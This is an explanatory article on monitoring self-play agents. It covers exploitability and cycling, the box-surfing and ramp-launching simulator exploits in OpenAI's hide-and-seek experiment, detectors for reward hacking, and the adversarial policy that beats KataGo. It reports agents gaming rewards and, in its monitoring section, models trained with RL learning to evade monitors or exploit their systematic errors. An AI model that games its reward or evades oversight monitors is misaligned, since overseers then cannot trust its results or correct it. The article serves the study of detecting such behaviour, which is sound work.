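# Monitoring and bounding unscripted behaviour in adversarial self-play agents

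## How self-play works and why it produces behaviour nobody wrote

Self-play trains a program for a competitive task by having it play against copies or earlier versions of itself, or against other programs that learn alongside it. The designers supply the rules of the game, a score for each outcome and a learning algorithm, but they don't supply tactics. The program develops those over a very large number of games.

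Arthur Samuel used a form of self-play for a checkers program in the 1950s, and in 1992 researchers at IBM used it to train TD-Gammon, a backgammon program that improved by playing against versions of itself. Programs for Go, chess, poker and the video games Dota 2 and StarCraft II followed. *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes an agent for the online strategy game Generals.io. The agent had no human games to copy, and it held first place on the public one-against-one ladder over a two-month deployment.

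Nobody writes the tactics, so nobody can find them by reading the source code. Unscripted behaviour is any tactic that training produced and no designer specified, whether or not it is harmful. Much of it is what self-play is meant to produce, but some of it is a fault that appears only when the opponent or environment changes, and the training score does not distinguish between the two.

### The training loop

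Self-play is usually combined with reinforcement learning, in which a program (the agent) learns by trial and error from a numerical reward. At each step the agent receives an observation, such as the position on a board or the cards in its hand, and picks an action. Its policy is the rule that turns observations into actions. In modern systems the policy is usually a neural network that gives a probability for each available action, and training adjusts the network's parameters to increase the expected total reward. In many games the only reward comes at the end, +1 for a win and −1 for a loss.

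Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *A Survey on Self-play Methods in Reinforcement Learning*, fit the published variants into a single loop. Stripped down, one pass through it goes like this:

1. The training program picks an opponent from a store of saved policies, and the agent plays a batch of games against it. The opponent's parameters stay fixed during the batch.
2. The game's scoring rule assigns a reward to each game, and the training program stores the reward together with the observations and actions that led to it.
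3. The learning algorithm changes the agent's parameters so that actions which preceded better results than expected become more probable, and the others less so.
4. The training program saves a copy of the updated agent, adds it to the store and decides which saved policy the agent will face next.

In vanilla self-play, the simplest version, the next opponent is always the newest copy of the agent. Many variants differ from it mainly in step 4.

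Unscripted behaviour comes from step 3. The update makes whatever came before a high score more probable, and it contains no term for why the designers wanted a win. It therefore reinforces a well-timed bluff, a new opening and the use of a bug in the physics engine in the same way. Step 4 then feeds the result back in, so a tactic that works changes the next opponent and therefore which tactics work against it.

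### Best response, equilibrium and exploitability

A two-player game is zero-sum when one side loses whatever the other gains. Chess is zero-sum, and so is two-player poker if the house takes nothing. A best response is the policy that scores highest against a given opponent, assuming the opponent does not change. A Nash equilibrium is a pair of policies that are best responses to each other, so neither player gains by switching alone. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Self-Play in Imperfect-Information Games* (Heinrich and Silver, 2016) describes it as a fixed point of self-play, so if training reached an equilibrium, neither player could improve its score by changing its policy further.

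In a two-player zero-sum game every equilibrium gives the same expected score, which game theorists call the value of the game. That makes it possible to grade a policy without naming a particular opponent. Cloud, Wang and Kerr (2022), in *Anticipatory Fictitious Play*, define exploitability as the value of the game minus the policy's score against its worst possible opponent:

exploitability(x) = v* − min over y of u(x, y)

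Here x is the policy under examination, y ranges over every policy the opponent could use, u is x's expected score, and v* is the value of the game. If exploitability is zero, no opponent can keep x's expected score below v*. When the two players' positions differ, as in poker, researchers usually average exploitability over both.

Rock-paper-scissors shows why this number matters. If a win counts +1, a loss −1 and a tie 0, the value of the game is 0, and the equilibrium is to play each move a third of the time. An agent might instead play rock 50% of the time, paper 30% and scissors 20%.

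| Opponent | Agent wins | Agent loses | Agent's average per round |
|---|---|---|---|
| A copy of the agent | 31% | 31% | 0 |
| Always rock | 30% | 20% | +0.1 |
| Always scissors | 50% | 30% | +0.2 |
| Always paper | 20% | 50% | −0.3 |

The agent breaks even against itself but loses 0.3 a round to an opponent that always plays paper. No other policy does better against the agent, so its exploitability is 0.3. The zero in the first row doesn't measure how well the agent plays, because any policy in a symmetric zero-sum game averages exactly zero against its own copy. An agent that always plays rock also breaks even against itself, yet its exploitability is 1, the highest possible in this game.

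So a self-play score can hide a weakness of any size. A win rate against the previous version also has a problem, though it looks like better evidence.

### Cycling

Suppose vanilla self-play starts from an agent that always plays rock. The best response is an agent that always plays paper, the best response to that always plays scissors, and the next always plays rock again. Each agent beats its predecessor in every round, so a chart of win rates against the previous version would show uninterrupted progress even though exploitability stays at 1.

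Balduzzi, Garnelo and colleagues (2019), in *Open-ended Learning in Symmetric Zero-sum Games*, trace the failure to the method's implicit assumption that an agent which beats the latest version also beats all the earlier ones. This holds in a transitive game, where every agent has a rating and the result depends only on the difference between ratings. It fails in a cyclic game, where wins against some agents come with losses against others. They prove that any symmetric zero-sum game between trained agents splits into a transitive part and a cyclic part, and remark that few games are purely one or the other. StarCraft has a transitive part, because some ways of playing are simply bad, and a cyclic part, because its unit types counter one another much as rock, paper and scissors do. An agent in training can also forget how to beat an opponent it beat a week earlier.

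Hidden information and simultaneous moves make cycles more likely because they reward unpredictability. A player who must act without seeing the opponent's cards or move usually needs to randomise, which an algorithm that always settles on one best action cannot do. An algorithm that can randomise may still fail to reach the equilibrium, because its action probabilities often circle the equilibrium or drift away from it.

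### Training against the past

The classical remedy, fictitious play, dates from 1951. Each player computes a best response to the average of everything the opponent has played so far, instead of to the latest move. *Tie-breaking Agnostic Lower Bound for Fictitious Play* (2025) gives the exact sequence for rock-paper-scissors when ties go to the first move on the list: rock once, paper three times, scissors five times, rock seven times, and so on, with each run two moves longer than the last.

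After nine rounds the record contains one rock, three papers and five scissors. An opponent playing rock against this average would gain (5 − 3)/9, or about 0.22, per round. After 900 rounds the record contains 280 rocks, 300 papers and 320 scissors, and rock gains only 20/900, or about 0.02. Exploitability has fallen by a factor of ten over a hundred times as many rounds. Cloud and colleagues plot the path of the average, which spirals slowly inward around the equilibrium.

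The cycle continues, though. At any given moment the player is still in the middle of a long run of one move, and an opponent could beat that current policy every time. Only the average policy becomes safe. To get the guarantee, a team has to deploy that average rather than the newest policy, for instance by drawing one of the saved policies at random before each game.

The guarantee also does not cover every game. Julia Robinson proved in 1951 that the averages converge to an equilibrium in every two-player zero-sum game. In 1964, Lloyd Shapley produced a game similar to rock-paper-scissors, with three moves per player, in which they never converge. *Computing stable limit cycles of learning in games* (2026) describes how play in this game spirals outward from the equilibrium and settles into a permanent cycle of six steps. When the players' interests are not strictly opposed, remembering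 past play is not guaranteed to help.

Modern systems approximate fictitious play by keeping old versions of the agent and drawing opponents from them, either uniformly or with extra weight on those the agent still loses to. Heinrich and Silver used two neural networks per agent, one to learn a best response to the other players' past behaviour and one to imitate the agent's own average play. In Leduc hold'em, a poker game with six cards and two betting rounds, exploitability fell to 0.06. DQN, a standard reinforcement-learning method, stayed highly exploitable in the same game, and averaging its play over time did not fix this.

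In larger games, training against past opponents may not be enough. DeepMind's *AlphaStar* (2019), which announced a StarCraft II agent ranked above 99.8% of active players, reports that fictitious self-play did not produce strong agents in that game. DeepMind added exploiters, agents trained only to expose the main agent's flaws, and steered exploration towards strategies copied from human games. A related remedy, double oracle, alternately adds each side's best response to a growing pool of policies and solves the resulting game. It also appears in network defence.

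Researchers now dispute how much of this machinery is necessary. In *Reevaluating Policy Gradient Methods for Imperfect-Information Games*, Rudolph, Lichtlé and colleagues (2025) accept that naive self-play can end with a maximally exploitable policy, but they suspected that earlier comparisons had tuned it badly. They wrote code to compute exact exploitability in five games with millions of distinguishable situations each, and did over 7,000 training runs. When ordinary policy-gradient self-play, which uses the kind of update described in step 3, had the right settings, methods based on fictitious play and double oracle did not outperform it.

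The settings that matter seem to be the ones that hold the policy back. In the cleanest version the update maximises

expected score − α × (distance from a reference policy) − (1/η) × (distance from the current policy)

where α and η set the strength of the two penalties. With a reference policy that plays every move equally often, the first penalty stops the agent from collapsing onto a single move, which is exactly what goes wrong in rock-paper-scissors. The second keeps each step small. (A reference policy copied from human play is an anchor policy, and serves a different purpose in the game Diplomacy.) The Generals.io agent fits this picture, since it reached the top of its ladder by policy-gradient self-play without a population of opponents. Its ladder record is a record against the people and programs that turned up, however, and says little about its exploitability.

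### When nobody can compute the worst case

Computing exact exploitability requires searching the whole game. *Approximate Exploitability* (Timbers, Lockhart et al., 2020) puts the practical limit near two-player Texas hold'em with fixed bet sizes, which has about 10^14 decision points. Without fixed bet sizes, the game has around 10^160, and Go has about 10^170.

Timbers and colleagues estimate exploitability by freezing the agent and training a new opponent against it. Because the agent no longer changes, the opponent faces an ordinary single-agent learning problem, and its final score is a lower bound on the agent's true exploitability. In Leduc hold'em, where they could check the estimate, such an opponent found 93% of the exploitability of an agent trained by a standard method called A2C. That agent lost only 0.72 a game to a near-equilibrium program, but this result understated its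 weakness. A best response would have won about 2.4 a game from it, slightly more than from an agent that picks its actions at random. Opponents trained this way also learned to exploit an AlphaZero-style agent that the researchers had trained themselves.

If a trained opponent finds no exploit, that doesn't prove the agent has none, because a better opponent might find one. Exploitability is also a coarse measure in games like chess, where a strong player with one obscure losing line gets the same maximum score as a player who always resigns. Timbers and colleagues suggest also measuring how much training it took to find the exploit, which is probably more useful for deciding whether to deploy an agent.

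### Three kinds of unscripted behaviour

Some of the behaviour that self-play produces is good play that the designers did not know. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) retells the usual example, Move 37 by the Go program AlphaGo, which went against centuries of received wisdom and which human players have studied since. StarCraft professionals reacted similarly to AlphaStar. One, Diego Schwimer, called its play "unimaginably unusual" and wondered how much of the game professionals had really explored. This makes such systems harder to supervise, because an alarm that flags departures from expert practice would have flagged Move 37.

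Reward hacking is scoring well by a route the designers did not intend, such as exploiting a fault in the simulator (as in the hide-and-seek case), a fault in the grader, or a reward that measures slightly the wrong thing. *Toward Training Superintelligent Software Agents through Self-Play SWE-RL* (2025) analyses a game in which a challenger sets tasks and a solver attempts them. The challenger's reward rises as the solver's success rate falls towards zero, with a penalty at exactly zero to discourage impossible tasks. The training program estimates the success rate from eight attempts. A task that the solver completes 5% of the time will show no successes about two times in three, so a capable challenger will set tasks with a somewhat higher success rate. But the reward does not depend on whether the solver learns anything. The paper argues that a sufficiently capable challenger could earn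 full reward in several ways while the solver learns nothing useful and progress stops. This argument is theoretical, and it differs from the usual case of a broken simulator because every component works as written.

Agents also learn tactics fitted only to the opponents they meet in training. *A Unified Game-Theoretic Approach to Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (Lanctot, Zambaldi and colleagues, 2017) measured this effect in a small game of laser tag on a grid. Several pairs of agents were trained in separate but identical runs, then agents from different runs were paired. In these new pairs, the agents earned 34.2% less reward than they had with their own training partners. In the extreme case, even superhuman Go programs lose to an adversarial policy, an agent trained only to beat one fixed opponent.

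Good play, tactics fitted to particular opponents, and hacks of the simulator or grader all raise the training score, so testers can't use the score to tell them apart. Changing the conditions works better. A tactic fitted to particular opponents loses its value when the opponents change, and a hack loses its value when someone repairs the simulator or grader. Good play should survive both changes. This test is imprecise because one tactic can depend on both a simulator fault and a weakness in an opponent, and it works only if the tester thinks of the right change to make.

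### Monitoring, bounding and auditing

Monitoring means noticing what an agent does while it trains or operates. Bounding means preventing some actions, whatever the agent has learned. Auditing means examining a particular version of the agent before or after use. These methods fail in different ways, though people often conflate them as "oversight". The agent that plays 50% rock, 30% paper and 20% scissors is simple enough to show how each one fails.

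An audit of this agent computes the last column of the table and reports an exploitability of 0.3. A monitor checks results as they come in. If an opponent starts to play paper every time, the agent loses nine points on average over thirty rounds, about twice the swing that chance alone would typically produce. The monitor will detect this, but only after the losses. A bound could be a component outside the policy that forces every move to a probability of at least 30%. No move can then exceed 40%, and no opponent, including one nobody has thought of, can gain more than 0.1 a round on average. The bound also limits the agent's own average gain to 0.1 a round, even against an opponent who always plays rock, whom an unbounded agent would learn to beat every time.

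It also matters whether the policy is frozen, meaning that its parameters no longer change, or keeps learning in service. The frozen agent will still be exploitable by 0.3 next year, so its audit stays accurate. An agent that keeps learning will respond to the paper player by shifting towards scissors, which fixes that weakness but makes it vulnerable to rock, and the old audit no longer describes its policy. A bound enforced from outside still holds, and a monitor still runs, though it has to judge "normal" against a changing baseline. In *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025) list cyclic behaviour and shifting conditions among the risks of systems that adapt to one another, and criticise developers for still testing AI systems mostly in isolation.

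### Why a new opponent makes old tests stale

Even when the policy is frozen, most tests measure only how it performs against particular opponents. Suppose a tester of the 50/30/20 agent has two test opponents, one that always plays rock and one that always plays scissors. The agent beats them by an average of 0.1 and 0.2 a round, and passes. Then somebody builds an opponent that always plays paper, and the agent loses to it by 0.3 a round. The agent's exploitability was 0.3 all along, but the tester underestimated it because neither of the first two opponents exploited the agent. *Modular Discovery of General Game-Playing Algorithms with Large Language Models* (2026) warns that tests against fixed opponents can reward brittle agents, which profit from those opponents' quirks but remain exploitable themselves.

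Rankings have the same problem. Balduzzi and colleagues point out that someone who has seen only rock and paper will conclude that paper is the better agent, and that any agent that looks dominated may belong to a cycle whose other members have not yet appeared. Each new opponent can complete such a cycle. Self-play produces new opponents at every pass through the loop, and a deployed agent faces a new one whenever an adversary learns something.

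A proof of low exploitability avoids this problem because it covers the worst case among all opponents the rules allow. Such proofs exist for games small enough to search, and they apply to the game as modelled. Network defence is too large to search, and a real attacker can use moves that the simulated game left out. Palmer, Parry and colleagues (2024), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Cyber Operations*, treat network defence as a contest between a red agent that attacks and a blue agent that defends, and list limiting the learned defender's exploitability as an open problem in the field.

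## Hide-and-seek: agents that exploited the simulator

In September 2019, OpenAI published an experiment in which teams of simulated agents played hide-and-seek. *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula* (Baker, Kanitscheider et al., 2019) reports roughly when each new tactic appeared, including some that the researchers had not wanted. The experiment remains one of the clearest records of self-play agents exploiting flaws in a simulator.

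The arena is a floor inside a physics simulator, with randomly generated walls and rooms and movable boxes and ramps. Agents move by applying a force to their own bodies. They can also grab an object or lock it in place, and only the team that locked an object can unlock it. Each game (an episode) starts with a preparation phase in which the seekers cannot move and neither team receives a reward. After that, the hiders receive +1 at each step if they are all out of the seekers' sight and −1 if any of them is seen. The seekers receive the opposite. The reward does not directly depend on the boxes or ramps, so an agent gains from moving one only if that helps its team hide or see the hiders.

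Six stages followed from this reward:

| Stage | First appeared (episodes) | What the agents did |
|---|---|---|
| Running and chasing | Early in training | Hiders ran away and seekers pursued them |
| Fort building | About 25 million | Hiders pushed boxes together or against walls and locked them to make a shelter |
| Ramp use | About 100 million | Seekers moved a ramp to the shelter and climbed in |
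| Ramp defence | About 110 million | Hiders took the ramps to the edge of the arena and locked them there during the preparation phase |
| Box surfing | About 380 million | Seekers climbed onto a box and rode it to the shelter |
| Surf defence | Before 500 million | Hiders locked every box before building |

Baker and colleagues had expected ramp defence to be the last stage, but the agents began surfing after another 270 million episodes. A team that stopped training at 200 million episodes would have reported four stages and no surfing. Smaller trial runs would not have revealed it either. When OpenAI computed each update from a quarter or less of the usual amount of experience, the agents did not even reach ramp defence in the episodes allotted.

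### Box surfing and the other exploits

By the time surfing appeared, the hiders were locking the ramps far from the shelter. The seekers learned to bring a box to a locked ramp, climb the ramp and step onto the box. A seeker standing on the box could grab it and push itself forward, and the box moved with the seeker.

A person standing on a crate can't drag it across a room by pulling on it, because the pull on the crate and the push of the person's feet cancel out. The agents could move a box this way because the simulator applied the movement force directly to an agent's body, even when the agent wasn't standing on the floor, without applying an opposite force to the box. The grab action tied the box to the agent, so the two moved together. Both rules are reasonable simplifications for an agent walking on the ground, but the designers apparently hadn't considered how they would combine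 when an agent stood on a box.

The technology publisher Packt listed three other surprises from OpenAI's account. Some hiders ran away with a box endlessly. Others exploited the contact physics to push ramps out of the play area, and seekers learned that running at a wall with a ramp at the right angle would launch them into the air. Physics engines advance in small time steps and separate overlapping bodies with a corrective force, which can be much too large if the bodies meet at an awkward angle. This seems to explain both ramp exploits.

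The designers dealt with the endless running by adding a penalty of −10 for agents that went too far outside the play area, which changed the reward but not the physics. They did not remove box surfing, and presented it as the fifth stage of a successful experiment. In the same paper, they also cite surfing as an example of agents exploiting inaccuracies in the environment, and leave designing environments without such behaviour to future research. Both descriptions are fair, because surfing was a clever answer to ramp defence but would be useless to a robot.

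The hiders stopped the seekers from surfing by locking the boxes, but this did not fix the fault in the simulator. Seekers could still exploit it against any hider that left a box unlocked.

### What OpenAI measured

The game is zero-sum, so a flat average reward can mean that both sides are improving or that neither is. Ratings such as Elo, which estimate strength from wins and losses, can show that a new version beats older ones. But OpenAI notes that they don't show whether the new version has found a new tactic or got better at an old one.

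Baker and colleagues recorded how far boxes and ramps moved and how many the agents locked, both during the preparation phase and afterwards. Fort building shows up as more box movement before the seekers are released, and ramp defence as more locked ramps. These statistics are good for dating a stage that researchers already know about, but much worse for discovering one. OpenAI gives the example of total movement, which omits direction, so a ramp pushed towards a shelter looks the same as one pushed away from it. A researcher who saw box movement jump at 380 million episodes would have reason to watch some games, but would have to watch them to find out that a seeker was on top of the box.

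The researchers also ran transfer tests, which retrain the agents on new tasks to see what skills they have picked up. The five tasks included counting objects, locking boxes in a particular order and building a shelter. One comparison group started from scratch, and another had previously learned by seeking out unfamiliar situations. Agents from hide-and-seek learned faster and finished better than both groups on three of the five tasks, though the advantage was modest. OpenAI attributes the mixed result to the agents' skills being entangled with the game, so an agent that could place boxes precisely to build a fort could not readily use that skill elsewhere. A more basic limitation for finding exploits is that each test targets an ability somebody expected the agents to acquire, so the tests would not have covered an unexpected behaviour such as riding a box.

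### Would an automatic monitor have noticed?

Some of the exploits would have been easy to detect. A program that checks every object's position would catch a ramp outside the arena the first time it happened, with hardly any false alarms, because no legitimate tactic puts a ramp there. The same check would catch a hider that runs out of the arena with a box. Surfing doesn't break such a simple rule. Someone could write a check for agents that travel while standing on an object, but only if they had already thought of surfing as a possibility.

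A program can instead sort the behaviour without predefined categories. Omidshafiei, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2022) tried this in *Beyond Rewards*, using policies that OpenAI had released from the experiment. Their method trains a neural network to reproduce the agents' actions from a compact code for each episode, so episodes with similar behaviour should end up with similar codes. They took 100 episodes from each of four stages, shuffled them together and withheld the labels. The resulting clusters matched OpenAI's labels well, and the method needed neither the reward nor access to the policies' internals.

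This is decent evidence that surfing would have stood out too, but the test covered only the four stages up to ramp defence, so it did not include surfing. The analysis also came after training and used an equal number of episodes from each stage, whereas a new tactic starts out rare. Omidshafiei and colleagues suggest a version that learns clusters during training, but somebody would still have to look at each new cluster and decide whether it was a problem.

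### Comparing an agent with one that people trust

A more direct approach is to measure how far a new policy departs from one whose behaviour people have already accepted. *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt, 2022) presents this as a research problem, behavioural anomaly detection, and provides a benchmark for it.

"The Effects of Reward Misspecification" proposed anomaly detection because reward hacking can begin abruptly. The researchers trained agents in four simulated environments, including road traffic and the response to an epidemic, with rewards that were slightly wrong. In one traffic task, the reward was average speed, but the real aim was short commutes. A larger network learned a strategy that smaller ones had not found. It held its own cars still so that the other cars could go faster, which raised the average speed but lengthened the average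 commute. More capable agents often scored higher on the faulty reward and lower on the real aim, sometimes with a sharp change at a particular size or amount of training. Extrapolating from weaker agents would have missed this change, much as 200 million episodes of hide-and-seek showed no sign that surfing would emerge.

In outline, their detectors work like this:

1. Take a trusted policy and the unknown policy, and collect situations from runs in the simulator.
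2. In each situation, compute the probability that each policy gives to every available action.
3. Measure the distance between the two sets of probabilities.
4. Combine the distances into a single score, and flag the unknown policy if the score exceeds a threshold.

For step 3 they used two standard measures. With p for the trusted policy's probabilities and q for the unknown policy's, the Hellinger distance is

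H(p, q) = √(1 − Σ √(pᵢqᵢ))

where the sum runs over the actions. It is 0 when the policies agree exactly and 1 when they never choose the same action. The Jensen–Shannon divergence takes the average of the two distributions and measures how far each lies from that average. It behaves similarly.

Suppose a trusted seeker standing beside a box walks on 70% of the time, pushes the box 20% of the time and climbs it 10% of the time. A seeker that walks on 60% of the time, pushes 30% and climbs 10% has a Hellinger distance of about 0.08 from the trusted seeker. For one that walks on 10% of the time, pushes 20% and climbs 70%, the distance is 0.52. Any threshold between 0.08 and 0.52 would separate the two seekers.

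Step 4 is difficult because averaging over an episode can hide a single decisive departure. A hide-and-seek episode lasts 240 timesteps. If the climbing seeker differs from the trusted one at only one decisive timestep, its average distance is only 0.002, while a seeker that differs harmlessly by 0.08 at every timestep averages 0.08. The harmless seeker therefore looks nearly forty times more suspicious. Using the range of the distances instead of the mean would reveal the single large departure, but one odd timestep can also be noise.

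Pan and colleagues tested three detectors, two based on means and one on the range, and scored each by AUROC, the probability that it gives a randomly chosen bad policy a higher score than a randomly chosen acceptable one. Guessing scores 50%. The mean Jensen–Shannon detector reached 89% on one traffic task but 45% on the epidemic task. The range detector reached 88% on the epidemic task but 57% on another traffic task. Every detector fell below 60% on at least one task. The exact figures are unreliable because each task had only 10 to 23 policies, so one badly ranked policy could shift a score by around ten points. Even so, a team with a new environment could not have known from these results which detector to use.

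Action probabilities may also be the wrong thing to compare. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, argue for comparing the states that two policies visit, because a small difference in actions can lead to very different outcomes. In surfing, the seeker grabs a box and moves forward, which are both ordinary actions, but it does them while on top of the box. A comparison of states would show the seeker crossing open floor at box height, a state no trusted seeker had visited.

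Choosing a trusted policy is also a problem in hide-and-seek, because there were no human games to copy. A team could have trusted an early version of the agents, such as one from the running-and-chasing stage, but then fort building and nearly everything after it would have set off the alarm.

### Detecting reward hacking during training

Since 2022, much of the progress has been in language models. These models also learn shortcuts through reinforcement learning, such as writing code that passes a grader without solving the problem. A monitor can get more information from their internal activations, the numbers the network computes as it works, than from the final action.

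Ustaomeroglu and Qu (2026), in *Proactive Monitoring and Mitigation of Reward Hacking in Recursively Improving AI*, built a monitor for a coding model that almost never cheated. A second model wrote examples of cheating, of considering a cheat and rejecting it, and of honest work. The researchers ran this text through the coding model, trained the monitor on the resulting activations, and then froze the monitor. After further reinforcement learning, the coding model cheated often. The frozen monitor caught all 278 of its hacked responses and wrongly flagged 14 of 275 clean ones, though ten of those 14 contained some reasoning about a cheat.

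This is far better than the detectors of 2022, and the monitor kept working after the model had changed. But detecting box surfing is a different problem. Ustaomeroglu and Qu knew which kinds of cheating to expect and could have a model write examples. The equivalent for hide-and-seek would be a monitor trained on staged examples of box surfing, which would require someone to have thought of box surfing beforehand.

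*Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) includes a simple baseline for estimating when hacking began. A language model inspects three examples from each of 16 evenly spaced points in a training run, and the estimated onset is the first suspicious point that later points support. In a hide-and-seek run of 500 million episodes, the points would be about 30 million episodes apart, so ramp use and the ramp defence that followed it only 10 million episodes later could both begin between two points. If a tactic appears in a tenth of episodes, the three examples from a point will also miss it 73% of the time.

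Penalising the agent whenever the monitor fires creates a feedback loop, because training then changes the behaviour that the monitor has to detect. *hacktrace* (2026), which describes a detector that works while a model is writing code, makes this point. In one comparison it cites, such a penalty nearly eliminated the hacking, but in other work reinforcement learning taught models to evade the monitor. Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026), in *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, found that a monitor's accuracy before training was a poor guide to its accuracy during training. Whether its mistakes followed a pattern mattered more, since a model can learn to exploit systematic errors but not random ones. A monitor that only reports to people puts less pressure on the agent to evade it, though some remains if they keep restarting training until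 the alarms stop.

### False alarms when bad episodes are rare

AUROC measures how well a detector ranks cases, but a working monitor needs a threshold, and a detector that ranks cases well may still have only poor thresholds to choose from. *SwarmReconGuard* (2026) tests detectors for groups of software agents that scout a target together while each looks harmless alone. One detector had an AUROC of 0.84 on types of attack left out of its training, but it caught only 39% of those attacks when its threshold was set to give about 4.5% false alarms.

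Even an excellent monitor can produce mostly false alarms when aberrant behaviour is rare. Suppose one episode in 10,000 is aberrant, and a monitor catches 99% of aberrant episodes and wrongly flags 1% of normal ones. In a million episodes, it would catch 99 of the 100 aberrant ones but also flag 9,999 of the 999,900 normal ones, about 100 false alarms for each correct one.

The monitor of Ustaomeroglu and Qu can go through the same arithmetic. It caught everything in their test and wrongly flagged 5.1% of clean responses. If both rates carried over to settings where hacking is rarer, the results would be:

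| Share of episodes that are aberrant | False alarms per true alarm (99% caught, 1% wrongly flagged) | False alarms per true alarm (100% caught, 5.1% wrongly flagged) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 0.01 | 0.05 |
| 1 in 100 | 1 | 5 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 101 | 509 |

About half the responses in their test were hacks, so it was close to the first row. Such a test is a sensible way to measure a detector, but it is little help in estimating how many alarms someone would have to read once the detector is deployed.

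A second monitor would help if it made its mistakes independently. Two monitors that each wrongly flag 1% of normal episodes would both flag only one normal episode in 10,000, which brings the ratio down to about one false alarm per true alarm. In practice, monitors trained on similar data tend to misclassify the same episodes.

Self-play offers another way out, because a tactic that works becomes more common. Suppose the 99% monitor is run on 10,000 episodes from each saved version of the agents. If nothing is wrong, it raises about 100 alarms, give or take 10. If surfing spreads to one episode in a hundred, it raises about 198. That increase is far too large to be chance, although someone would have to look at the episodes to tell which alarms were genuine. If surfing occurs in only one episode in 10,000, it adds a single alarm to the usual 100, which is too few to distinguish from normal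 variation. Counting alarms should therefore work quite well for a tactic that training is reinforcing, but it won't help with a rare failure that does its damage the first time.

### New tactics and harmful ones

All of this assumes that aberrant episodes are bad. A distance from a trusted policy measures only how different the behaviour is, so it would have flagged AlphaGo's Move 37 too. Fort building was probably as large a departure from running and chasing as surfing was from fort building. A better threshold can't fix this, because a good tactic may be more unusual than a bad one.

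Opryshko, Jain and Gilitschenski (2026), in *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL*, compared three policies in each of four small grid games: a safe but mediocre one, one that hacked the reward, and one that played the intended game well. They tested whether any penalty for departing from the safe policy would make the good policy score higher than both of the others. With one method of turning the learned values into action probabilities, such a penalty existed in all ten runs of one game and in no runs of the other three. With another method, it existed in at most six of ten runs in any game. In Rocks and Diamonds, where a switch makes worthless rocks appear valuable, no such penalty existed with either method, because a penalty strong enough to rule out the hack also ruled out the good policy.

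A smaller experiment with the word game Wordle reached the same conclusion. *A gated Wordle testbed for hacking-vs-benign attribution from logs*, a LessWrong forum post, used records of an old policy's play to judge new policies, and raised a warning when a new policy differed too much from the old one for the records to be a reliable guide. The warning flagged every hacking policy examined, but also the best of the honest improvements. None of six diagnostics passed the post's test for being specific to hacking.

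Opryshko and colleagues propose testing each new experience before the agent learns from it. The program simulates some further training with the experience and without it, then scores both resulting policies by the agent's current estimate of what is worth having. It discards the experience if learning from it would lower that score. This prevented hacking in the grid games and in three simulated robot tasks while performance kept improving. The method needs some initial data free of hacks, and it fails if the agent already values the exploit.

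That last condition would probably make it fail in hide-and-seek. A surfing seeker really does see more hiders, which is what it is rewarded for. The flaw was in the physics rather than the reward, so no estimate based on the reward would score surfing lower. Surfing is an exploit because the designers did not mean agents to move that way, and the game's data contains no record of what they intended.

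Repairing the simulator would show that surfing depends on a flaw in it. If agents could push themselves forward only while standing on the floor, surfing would stop, but forts and ramps would work as before. An anomaly detector can suggest which episodes to replay under the new rule, but a person still has to watch a seeker ride a box across the floor and work out which rule is missing.

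## Go: superhuman programs that lose to a trained opponent

A program can implement the rules of Go exactly, so a Go agent can't exploit faulty physics as the hide-and-seek agents did. Any serious weakness must be in what the agent has learned. In 2022, researchers found such a weakness in KataGo, then the strongest publicly available Go program, by training a second program only to beat it.

In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a board of 19 by 19 points. Connected stones of one colour form a group, and the empty points next to a group are its liberties. A player captures a group by filling its last liberty. Whoever controls more of the board at the end wins.

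### How KataGo learns, and why it looked safe

KataGo, which David Wu released in 2019, has a neural network whose two main outputs are a probability for each possible move and an estimate of the chance of winning. Before moving, KataGo uses both outputs to explore a tree of possible continuations, one position at a time. Each of these steps is called a visit, and the search budget is the number of visits per move.

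At each of its own turns in the tree, the search follows the move c with the highest value of

V(c) + α × P(c) × √(N(x) − 1) / (1 + N(c))

Here x is the position before the move, V(c) is the average estimate over the positions already explored after c, and P(c) is the network's probability for c. N is the number of positions explored from a given point onwards, and α is a constant. Suppose α is 1 and the search has explored 101 positions from x. A move with V = 0.6, P = 0.5 and 80 explored positions scores about 0.66. A move with V = 0.5, P = 0.2 and only 5 explored positions scores about 0.83, so the search explores that move next.

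During self-play, KataGo uses this search for both sides. Training then shifts the network's move probabilities towards the moves that the search preferred, and its estimates towards the actual results. Because the search corrects some of the network's mistakes, this training gives the next search better probabilities and estimates to start from.

Wang, Gleave and colleagues estimate in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) that KataGo matched a weak professional without search and surpassed every human beyond about 128 visits per move. Such a program seemed likely to resist simple tricks. Its training opponent was always trying to win, so self-play should have found and removed the easy exploits. According to a 2020 theory, games like Go also become more transitive as skill rises, which would leave few rock-paper-scissors loops among the best players. And people had played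 against KataGo and used it for analysis for three years without, as far as Wang and colleagues know, exploiting the weaknesses described in the paper.

### Training an adversary against a frozen target

The audit went like this:

1. The researchers froze KataGo's newest network. They could run it on any position, but they didn't use its parameters.
2. They gave the adversary a much smaller network with random parameters. Starting from scratch encouraged it to look for weaknesses in KataGo instead of becoming a slightly stronger copy.
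3. The adversary played against KataGo and learned only from its own moves, because learning from KataGo's moves would have taught it to imitate KataGo.
4. When the adversary searched ahead, it used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies.
5. The opponent got harder as the adversary improved. Training began with early versions of KataGo that used no search, moved on to the newest version, and then increased that version's search up to 131,072 visits.
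6. The researchers checked whether the adversary had simply become better at Go. They looked for a loop in which it beat KataGo, KataGo beat ordinary players, and ordinary players beat it.

The adversary's search predicts KataGo's replies with KataGo's own network, so it can discover that KataGo will fall into a trap that a competent opponent should see. An ordinary search would reject such a trap because it assumes that the opponent evaluates positions as the searcher does.

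This prediction models KataGo without search, so it underestimates KataGo when KataGo does search. Simulating KataGo's full search at every step would fix that, but it multiplies the computation by KataGo's search budget. The simpler prediction was usually good enough. In 50 games against KataGo with a million visits, the adversary using it lost nine, including five in which it had reached a winning position. A fuller simulation found the winning move in all five.

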